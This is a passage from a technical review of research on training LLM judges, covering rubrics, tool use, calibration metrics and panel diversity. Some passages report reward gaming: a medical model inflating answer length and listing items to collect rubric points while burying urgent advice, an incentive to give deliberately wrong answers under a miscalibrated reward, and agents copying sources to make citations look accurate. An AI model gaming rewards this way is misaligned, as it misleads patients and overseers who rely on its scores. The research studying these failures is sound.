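They also tried DeepSeek's approach, using GPT-5.2 to grade the critiques, and found little effect. This doesn't refute the DeepSeek result, because GPT-5.2 had not been trained on experts' grades of critiques, the judge was much smaller than DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek measured the quality of critiques rather than their usefulness for revising solutions.

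A medical version could give the copy a pharmacist's note on each case. A judge that has already learned that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin, but seldom mentions it, could learn to raise the interaction without the note. It might even memorise a fact from the notes about a new antibiotic, but it could not infer the effects of another new drug that the notes don't cover.

### Letting the judge run code

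Some checks are easy to describe but hard for a language model to carry out in prose. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a letter in capitals with at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B read two answers, counted 23 Os in one and 20 in the other, and then preferred the second, partly because it supposedly had more. The trained judge, TIR-Judge, wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60. The program also showed that the second letter wasn't entirely in capitals, so TIR-Judge chose the first.

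To train TIR-Judge, the researchers used about 26,000 sets of responses with known preferences and let the judge run up to three programs per verdict. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict if the format was right and any code ran without errors, 0.1 for any other correct verdict, and 0 for a wrong one. For one version, they alternated this reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own successful attempts.

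Access to code helped little without training. On PPE Correctness, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% without code and 65.7% with it, while the trained version scored 75.7%. On the part of the test that checks whether answers follow precise instructions, the scores were 58.4%, 60.8% and 80.8%, in the same order. Judges trained with code did better on reasoning and instruction-following than judges trained on the same data without it, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

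The base model already knew what the letter had to contain and could write simple programs, so this criterion was composable. Verdict rewards taught the judge to combine those abilities, and the computer did the counting reliably. This works only when a program can perform the check, and no program can tell whether two drugs are safe together without data about them. The training also discouraged running code on medical questions, because a judge that ran any code on a safety or general-helpfulness question lost 90% of the reward for a correct verdict.

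### Writing criteria from retrieved evidence

Documents can supply facts that neither the judge nor a program contains. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used documents to inform the rubrics for training a research agent, a model that searches for sources and writes a long answer with citations. They trained an agent rather than a judge, but the same difficulty applies to both, since a model that writes a rubric from memory can't include evidence it hasn't learned.

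Before training, the system searches the web for each question and gives the results to a language model, which writes the first criteria. During training, that model reads several of the agent's answers and their sources. It then adds criteria that reward useful new information or penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate.

In one comparison, the researchers kept the rubrics fixed and trained for 500 steps from the same starting point. The average score over four tests was 54.7 before training, 54.8 after training with one general rubric for every question, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and 56.7 with rubrics based on search. Search had its largest advantage over memory on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations (37.9 to 34.8), but memory was slightly better on a test about scientific literature (83.2 to 82.8), so the overall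 advantage of search is modest. Updating the rubrics during training added as much as 2 more points.

The system could still discard a useful new criterion. To keep the list short, it removes any newly written criterion on which all the agent's answers get the same score. If every answer omits the interaction between simvastatin and a new antibiotic, they all score 0 on a criterion requiring a warning, and the system deletes it. The system keeps criteria from the initial search, so it matters whether that search finds the drug's official label.

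Retrieval also leaves the judge's own knowledge unchanged, so the judge will need another search for the next drug. It will accept a false criterion if the search returns a bad source, such as a retracted trial.

### More training data and mid-training

Judges can reach high scores without reinforcement learning. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, called FARE, by supervised fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples. The tasks included comparing answers, checking them against a reference and finding the faulty step in a solution. On JudgeBench, counting a verdict as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders, the 20-billion-parameter FARE scored 64.3%, compared with 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter J1. The 8-billion-parameter FARE scored 55.7%, compared with 42.0% for the J1 of the same size.

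These comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the data and the base model. The larger FARE started from gpt-oss-20B, which already scored 59.4% on JudgeBench, nearly matching the large J1. The next table compares the FARE judges with the models they started from.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
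| PPE Correctness | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| When2Call (judging tool use, both orders) | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench (finding the faulty step) | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |

The gains were much larger on the last two tests, tool use and faulty steps. For tool use, the researchers inserted specific errors into correct function calls, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type. For faulty steps, the label marks where the mistake is, so a judge that guesses is seldom right. These more informative labels may have taught the judges more than ordinary preference pairs did, although the base models may have had more room to improve on these tasks.

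FARE's supervision also resembles verdict rewards. For each example, the model wrote four outputs, and the researchers kept one at random from those with the correct verdict, or discarded the example if all four were wrong. A judge that guessed at random would pass this filter on 94% of pairwise comparisons. FARE learned mostly from critiques its own model had written, so it could hardly have acquired a fact that the model lacked.

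Mid-training is better suited to missing facts. Developers continue pretraining the model on selected documents, such as drug labels or guides to trial design, before teaching it to judge. The earlier experiments with word problems suggest a small amount of mid-training may be enough, but they involved tiny models and arithmetic, so the right amount for a judge is still a guess. Developers also have to know which knowledge is missing, and the documents they choose won't cover later drugs.

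### When a written criterion fails

Writing a criterion into a rubric doesn't ensure that a judge applies it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

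To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content each criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some of the original responses may already have lacked the required content, but the judges were clearly crediting many answers on some other basis.

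Fan and Yoon had the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Removing these checks from their full method lowered the score on difficult medical conversations by 1.2 points and on questions about dental X-rays by 2.6. They trained each version only once, so these differences are uncertain. The same judge also gives all three scores, so it could get them all wrong if it doesn't understand the requirement.

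A rubric can also fail when the judge applies each criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a reward that added up points for separate criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model scored both, so the figures don't show how doctors would have rated the answers.

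The trained model wrote about four times as much as it had before training. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Under the additive reward, naming a medical item without analysing it raised an answer's score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the answer's most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore make up for a missed emergency by earning easy points elsewhere.

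The researchers blame the loss on adding up points for separate criteria, rather than on the criteria themselves. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge score the whole list at once raised it to 36.7, while making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. How the points are combined matters, but even the better methods recovered less than 40% of the loss. Some of what the physicians valued, such as putting the urgent advice first, may not have been in the training rubrics.

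### Matching the method to the missing criterion

No experiment has compared these methods on the same missing criterion, so the table is partly inference from what each one adds.

| Method | Latent criterion | Composable criterion | Absent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the critique | Good fit, since valid reasons earn more than guesses | Helps once some critique combines the checks | Little help |
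| Imitating a copy that sees the reference | Good fit | Good fit if the copy can combine the checks | May teach facts in the references, but not others |
| Running code | Seldom needed | Good fit if a program can do the hard part | Helps only with access to outside data |
| Rubrics from retrieved evidence | A plain written rule may be enough | Helps if the rubric splits the task into steps | Supplies the fact for one case at a time |
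| Fine-tuning on the judge's own correct outputs | Makes existing checks more reliable | Helps once some output combines the checks | Little help |
| Mid-training | Seldom needed | Can strengthen weak component skills | Best fit for lasting knowledge |

If a judge knows that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin but still passes an answer that combines them, the simplest remedy is to add a line about drug interactions to its prompt. If the judge then mentions the interaction but still passes the answer, training should reward critiques only when the verdict follows from them. If a judge knows that clarithromycin inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4 and that CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin, but never connects the two facts, it may only need a rubric that covers them one after the other.

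For the new antibiotic, someone has to supply the fact, either in a retrieved document or through further training. Even then, the judge may not use it. For example, a judge that read the drug's label during mid-training could still hold the fact only as a latent criterion. It would then need some of the same training as the judge that already knew about clarithromycin.

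## Whether reinforcement learning makes judges overconfident

A judge that knows nothing about a new antibiotic can still be useful if its confidence reflects that. A developer can send an answer recommending the drug to a pharmacist if the judge gives it a 55% chance of being safe, but probably won't if the judge gives it 99%. Training on verdict rewards may not teach the judge the criterion it lacks, so it matters whether that training also makes the judge overconfident.

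### Measuring a judge's confidence

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

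ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives half its verdicts 90% confidence and the rest 60%, and is right on 75% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

ECE can mislead in two ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. ECE also falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate without changing its confidence. If a judge always reports 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate. Raising its accuracy from 60% to 75% therefore lowers its ECE from 0.40 to 0.25, although it is no better at recognising its own mistakes.

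The Brier score avoids the first problem. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the confidence and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time. One always reports 70% confidence. The other is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the rest, and reports those percentages as its confidence. Both have an ECE of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.17, because the second judge's confidence shows which of its verdicts are more likely to be wrong and need checking.

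Researchers can measure a judge's confidence by the probability of its verdict token, by a percentage it states, or by how often repeated samples agree. These measures can differ widely for the same judge. Once the judge has written a critique favoring one response, the probability of the matching verdict token is close to 1, even if another sampled critique would have favored the other response. Agreement across samples captures that variation but requires perhaps ten critiques per pair. A stated percentage requires only one critique, but the judge may never have learned to match that percentage to its accuracy.

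### What each reward encourages

Suppose answer A is better with probability 0.7, given everything the judge can work out about the pair. If the judge chooses A in a fraction f of its samples, its average verdict reward is

0.7f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0.3 + 0.4f

If A is the right verdict 70% of the time, a judge that always chooses A earns an average reward of 0.70, while one that chooses A 70% of the time earns only 0.58. Training therefore favours unanimous samples, and anyone who treats agreement between samples as confidence will see 100% confidence in a verdict that is right 70% of the time. A KL penalty does little to prevent this. With β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy turns a base judge that picks A in 70% of samples into one that picks it in 99%.

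Always choosing A maximizes accuracy, and the judge could still state that it is 70% sure. But a reward for the verdict doesn't depend on the stated percentage, so it doesn't train the judge to report its confidence accurately.

Rewarding a graded score doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. DeepSeek's proof judge earned 1 − |s′ − s| for reporting s′ when the experts' score was s. If a proof has a 60% chance of deserving 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0, the expected reward is 0.6s′ + 0.4(1 − s′), or 0.4 + 0.2s′. Reporting the average score, 0.6, earns 0.52 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.60. The expected reward is highest at the median of the possible scores, which here is 1, so the judge does best by giving the proof full marks despite a 40% chance of a fatal error.

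With a squared difference, the best report is the true probability. If the judge reports a probability q that A is better and earns 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the label favours A and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is

1 − 0.7(1 − q)² − 0.3q²

The expected reward is highest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.79. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.75, and reporting 1 gives 0.70. A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is always highest when the judge reports the true probability.

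Many models give an answer and then their confidence in it. A Brier reward alone doesn't train such a judge to choose the better answer, because picking A with 70% confidence has the same expected score as picking B with 30% confidence. A model solving a mathematics problem can even get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding the two rewards together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

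R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer that is right with probability p earns p² on average if the model reports its confidence honestly. Choosing A with 70% confidence therefore earns 0.49, and choosing B with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

### Evidence from models that solve problems

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to answer questions from supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. They trained one version with RLCR and another with a reward for correctness alone, then tested both on six other sets of questions. All the confidence figures are stated percentages.

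| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the correctness reward lowered ECE, but only because the model became more accurate. The model's ECE equals its error rate on both sets of tasks, so it must have assigned almost complete certainty to nearly every answer. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task, with a loss of less than one point of accuracy.

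The improvement came mostly from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped that analysis, its ECE was only 0.09. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

In Ma, Wen and colleagues' *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the effect of reinforcement learning on overconfidence depended on the source of the confidence score. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using GRPO with a correctness reward, and its average confidence on one set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five tests, they measured how far confidence exceeded accuracy in the bins where it was too high. When they took confidence from token probabilities, this excess rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although overall ECE fell. When the model stated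 its confidence as a percentage, the excess fell from 0.426 to 0.363, but the percentages became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is chance.

Ma and colleagues argue that training an overconfident model to be more accurate conflicts with calibrating it. The model tends to be more confident in correct solutions, so making them more likely also raises its average confidence. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR reached 56.5% and 0.139 in the same setting. The ordinary GRPO model scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR was therefore less than a point less accurate than GRPO on average, though it was 7 points less accurate on the 2024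 competition problems.

DCPO's confidence reward is based on the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a target. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this is not a proper scoring rule. It still works fairly well because the target partly depends on the share of the group's attempts that were correct, which can be an intermediate value such as 0.7 when the model is unsure. This would help a judge less, because if all eight samples give the same verdict, the share is either 0 or 1 and the reward favours claiming certainty.

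Tan and colleagues compared several rewards on question answering and mathematics, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter model. Rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident models, while RLCR's reward produced well-calibrated ones. With a Brier reward alone, accuracy fell below 0.1% on every dataset, as expected, because a model can maximize that reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

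Even with a correctness reward, too much weight on calibration can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. When Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier term in RLCR's reward, accuracy on questions about incomplete sources fell from 20.3% to 9.6% for the hardest questions and from 63.2% to 53.0% for the easiest. With the doubled term, giving an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and reporting 30% confidence yields an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence yields 0, which is better. The same incentive exists whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. A pairwise judge wouldn't have it unless the format allowed the judge to refuse to choose, because the better of two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

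### Evidence from judges

The results for judges trained on verdicts are mixed. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared the J1 judges with the models they started from, which received only a judging prompt. The table shows ECE on PPE Correctness, one of the tests J1's developers used. Agreement is the share of ten samples that gave the same verdict.

| Model | Stated, prompted | Stated, J1 | Agreement, prompted | Agreement, J1 |
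|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.208 | 0.144 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.145 | 0.130 |

The small judge became worse calibrated on both measures, the large one improved, and the Qwen judge changed little. Changes in accuracy explain some of this. J1 reports that training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on this test by about 7 points, which is close to the 6-point fall in its agreement ECE. Its samples probably agreed about as often as before but were right more often. The small judge's accuracy rose by 4.5 points while its agreement ECE rose by 9. If it was overconfident throughout, agreement among its samples must have risen by about 13 points. Only the small judge was trained with a KL penalty, which evidently didn't preserve its uncertainty.

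On JudgeBench, the two larger judges' stated confidence became slightly worse calibrated while their agreement became better calibrated, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same judge depending on which measure they used.

The trained judges' activations still contained information about whether their verdicts were right. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on these activations to predict whether each verdict was correct. On PPE Correctness, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) for the three J1 judges was between 0.018 and 0.069. The probes' training labels may account for some of this low error, but adding a small probe to a J1 judge could still give much better estimates of whether a verdict was correct than the judge's own.

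General-purpose judges can be overconfident without any training on verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured an expected calibration error of 0.39 to 0.47 for GPT-4o, depending on the method used to obtain its confidence. A newer judge, gpt-6-luna, looks better calibrated. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), its confidence closely tracked how often people agreed with each other about a comparison. Studies of reinforcement learning therefore need calibration figures for the base model, since some of the trained judge's overconfidence may predate training.

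*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to train calibrated judges. It uses GRPO with a Brier reward on 50,000 pairs, each with a single label. The judges report the probability that the second answer is better, and that probability also determines the verdict. This avoids the problem of judges picking the worse answer with low confidence, so no separate correctness reward is needed.

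The Qwen judge's ECE fell from 0.169 with a prompt to 0.102 after training. The Gemma judge's ECE hardly changed, from 0.087 to 0.088, but its Brier score fell from 0.145 to 0.095 and its agreement with the majority label rose from 78.9% to 87.1%. The Gemma judge got better at predicting which answer would win, but its percentages matched its accuracy no better than before. Rescaling the untrained Gemma judge's verdict probabilities with a single number gave an ECE of 0.083 without changing any verdicts.

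The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so these judges learned to match its simulated preferences. Li and colleagues also didn't train a judge on the same pairs with an ordinary verdict reward, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the Brier reward.

### Is reinforcement learning itself to blame?

One objection is that overconfidence comes from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Comparisons among solvers largely support this. Damani and colleagues trained the same model on the same questions with two different rewards, and one resulting model's expected calibration error (ECE) was more than ten times the other's.

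But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that standard GRPO made models overconfident even when the reward was a proper scoring rule. The cause was the step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For example, suppose the reward is a Brier score, the true probability of A is 0.7, and half of a group reports 0.65 while the other half reports 0.75. If the label is A, the higher report scores 0.06 more than the lower one. If the label is B, it scores 0.14 less. Since the label is A 70% of the time, the expected difference is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, so training doesn't push the judge away from 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, which removes the larger penalty for a confident mistake. The higher report then has an advantage of +1 when the label is A and −1 when it is B. Its average advantage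 is +0.4, so training pushes the judge towards certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the effect with simulated outcomes and with Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

| Training method | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
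|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO, another common algorithm | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest available value. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Tan and colleagues left out the division, and Damani and colleagues used a modified version of GRPO. The division might explain why the Gemma judge's ECE didn't improve, but nobody has tested this.

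Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make judges overconfident, but the usual way to train them, standard GRPO with a verdict reward, gives them no incentive to preserve uncertainty. Changing the reward may not be enough if the algorithm also contributes to the overconfidence.

### New answers, changing models and unseen flaws

Calibration only partly carries over to new tasks. RLCR's expected calibration error rose from 0.03 on its training task to 0.21 on other tasks, and from 0.10 to 0.25 when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. On unfamiliar tasks, the model could still assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

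Some methods guarantee a limit on a judge's error rate, but the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets a confidence threshold below which a pairwise judge must abstain. With a target of at most 10% errors among the remaining verdicts, the actual rate was 9.7–9.9%. The guarantee assumes that the new pairs are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, meaning they could have been drawn from the same pool. A stronger model's answers, or answers about a new drug, may break that assumption.

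A judge that supplies rewards faces a further difficulty, because the answers change as the other model learns. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during such training. They didn't use reinforcement learning to calibrate the judge. They took a 26-billion-parameter typed decision model, which returns probabilities without writing a critique, and averaged its output over the two orders of the options. They then fitted two numbers, a and b, on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models:

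r = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here p is the judge's probability that an answer is correct, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and r is the corrected probability. The fitted correction lowered a probability of 90% to about 85% and one of 50% to about 36%.

They froze the judge and used r to reward Qwen3-1.7B for solving mathematics problems. Over 25,600 solutions, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model and calibrated on the same labels. It remained slightly underconfident throughout the 100 training steps, with no sign that the solver had learned to fool it. The solver's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when an answer key supplied the rewards. With the ordinary judge, accuracy rose to 75.5%, a difference too small to show that a better-calibrated judge improves training.

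This test was fairly easy, since the judge was about 15 times the size of the solver and training was short. In Wang's experiment, a judge only six times the size of the model it judged ended up accepting mostly wrong answers. That judge had become badly overconfident, however well calibrated it was at the start.

The calibration of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge also weakened on harder problems. When they trained the solver only on problems it had mostly failed, the judge gave the solver's solutions an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were correct. The fit transferred reasonably well to general knowledge and instruction-following. On graduate-level science and code, however, only about three-quarters of the answers that the judge had initially scored above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to limits on what the judge can know. If it reads a program without running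 it, it can miss an unusual input that makes the program fail.

Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE for code from 0.142 to 0.090. But as long as a is positive, this kind of correction can't change which of two programs gets the higher score. The judge's confidence on code falls overall, but its scores still don't identify which program contains the hidden fault.

A judge can therefore be well calibrated and still lack a criterion. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 medical answers a 95% chance of being safe, and 950 of them are. Its ECE is zero, yet the 50 dangerous answers might all recommend the new antibiotic to patients who take simvastatin. If the antibiotic becomes popular and 200 of every 1,000 answers are dangerous, the judge will still give each one a 95% chance of being safe, but only 80% will be.

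Calibration training can help if the training set contains such failures and the judge can detect the circumstances in which they occur. The judge could learn that its verdicts are often wrong when an answer mentions an unfamiliar drug, and lower its confidence for other unfamiliar drugs too. It still couldn't determine whether the combination was dangerous, but its low confidence would send the case to a pharmacist.

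## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of judgments

A developer who can't trust a judge's confidence can sample several critiques from that judge or ask other judges, but this helps only if the opinions differ. A second critique from the same judge may catch a flaw that the first missed, and a different judge may catch one that the first judge would miss every time. Some flaws also trouble only some readers, so a judge that predicts that 40% of people would find an answer hateful is more useful than one that reports only the majority view.

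### When repeated checks help

Suppose a judge mentions a particular flaw in 30% of its critiques. The chance that at least one of eight critiques mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, if the critiques are independent, but only 30% if all eight are identical.

Training that makes a judge's critiques more alike can raise its accuracy on a single check while reducing the share of flaws it finds over repeated checks. For example, an untrained judge might review ten answers, each with a different flaw that it notices 30% of the time. If training makes it always notice six of the flaws and never notice the other four, one check finds 60% of the flaws instead of 30%, but eight checks also find 60%, down from 94%. A benchmark that takes one verdict per answer would show only the improvement.

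How a developer combines the checks also affects which flaws are caught. If 30% of critiques identify a flaw, a majority of eight will identify it only 6% of the time, so a majority vote usually discards it. Requiring an answer to pass every check keeps these rare objections but adds false alarms. If 5% of critiques wrongly and independently object to a sound answer, at least one of eight will object 34% of the time.

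### Variety within one judge

A verdict reward doesn't directly favour uniform critiques, but common reasons receive more updates than rare ones, so the rare ones can disappear.

Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of answers from models that solve problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that it made models sample fewer distinct answers, even to questions they hadn't solved, and overtraining can make a model lose solutions that its base model could find. The size of the loss depends on the reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared general-purpose models on 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning with rewards for following instructions preserved 99% of the base model's diversity, while rewards for correct code preserved 88%. Fully post-trained models were less diverse on average than models trained with reinforcement learning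 alone, so other stages of training may account for much of the loss. The fully post-trained models also scored higher on GSM8K, at 80–93% compared with 50–61%.

There is less evidence from judges. *MR. Judge* (2025) trained a judge of answers about images, and a majority vote over repeated samples still improved its accuracy after reinforcement learning, as it did for J4R. Its verdicts on the same pair must therefore still vary, although its critiques could all rely on the same few considerations. The judge described earlier, which wrote repetitive critiques with stock praise, used a much smaller vocabulary than a version also rewarded for matching human critiques. A vocabulary count for the untrained model would show whether training on verdicts had reduced variety or only failed to add it.

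A judge's verdict is nearly fixed once it has written a critique, so a single critique can hide the judge's uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that leaving out the written reasoning spread judges' probability over more scores and often improved performance, especially when the final score was the average instead of the most likely score.

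### Variety among judges

To find out how much a panel adds, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences. The label says whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. For k judges, the effective number of independent votes is

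n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges had 2.18 effective votes, meaning their panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation, φ, could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Simulated panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three datasets, about twice as many as the models. Reasoning before answering raised the correlation between judges to 0.456, so written critiques may make judges' mistakes more alike.

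Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended this work to 32 judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured the effective size of the panel in three ways. The first is Kohli's count of independent votes. The second is the number of randomly chosen people who would estimate the division of human opinion as accurately as the panel does:

ν_MSE = J / E

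E is the average squared gap between the share of judges and the share of people choosing each label, and J is the expected gap for one random person. The third measure, ν_H, is the number of random people whose deviations from overall human opinion would be as varied as the judges'. The table shows results for three sets of sentence-reasoning questions and one set of possibly toxic comments, for which the researchers used a different group of 32 judges.

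| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes (n_eff) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Accuracy about human opinion (ν_MSE) | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety of deviations (ν_H) | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The 32 judges therefore estimated human opinion about as well as two to four random people on the sentence questions, and worse than two on toxicity. The choice of judges mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members of panels made up of the five or seven most accurate judges, which raised ν_H by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked in the top six individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strongest judges had largely duplicated each other's judgments. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on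 new items.

The study can't show whether reinforcement learning contributed to this overlap, because it didn't compare any model before and after that training, and the 32 models differ in many other ways. The judges replied with a single label, so the results also can't show whether their reasons overlapped.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared AI judges before and after reinforcement learning. They made six judges by giving three small open models two prompts each, and trained the models with GRPO. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.174 to 0.153, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.21 to 3.40. This is weak evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes judges more alike. Training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, which came from the test set, and it raised average accuracy by just 0.7 points.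 The direction of the change also depended on which base models they included. They read each verdict from the model's token probabilities, without having it write a critique, so the test couldn't detect whether the judges' range of reasons narrowed.

The same researchers found that errors overlapped much more among leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but choosing judges from different companies evidently doesn't make their errors independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen judge's errors resembled a Gemma judge's more than a smaller Qwen judge's. When judges share an error, a vote can preserve it, as the five-judge vote on the capitals of former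 states did.

### One model imitating a panel

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single judge to reproduce a panel's deliberation. To create the training data, they had several strong models evaluate each pair of answers independently, then discuss any disagreements. A final judge decided the cases that discussion didn't settle.

In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both answers give 16 hours. One evaluator prefers the second answer because it is clearer, and another rates the two as equally good. Only the third evaluator points out that shirts dry at the same time, so the right answer is four hours. The final verdict is a tie, which matches the verdict of the evaluator that missed the error and rated both answers as good. A reward based only on the verdict would not distinguish that evaluator's reasoning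 from the reasoning of the one that found the error.

Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions that had reached the correct verdict and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write such discussions, including every evaluator's part. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. When the verdict is wrong, the model earns only the format reward if all the simulated evaluators agreed on it, but earns partial credit if at least one was right at first. This gives the model some incentive to include a dissenting view when the correct verdict is uncertain.

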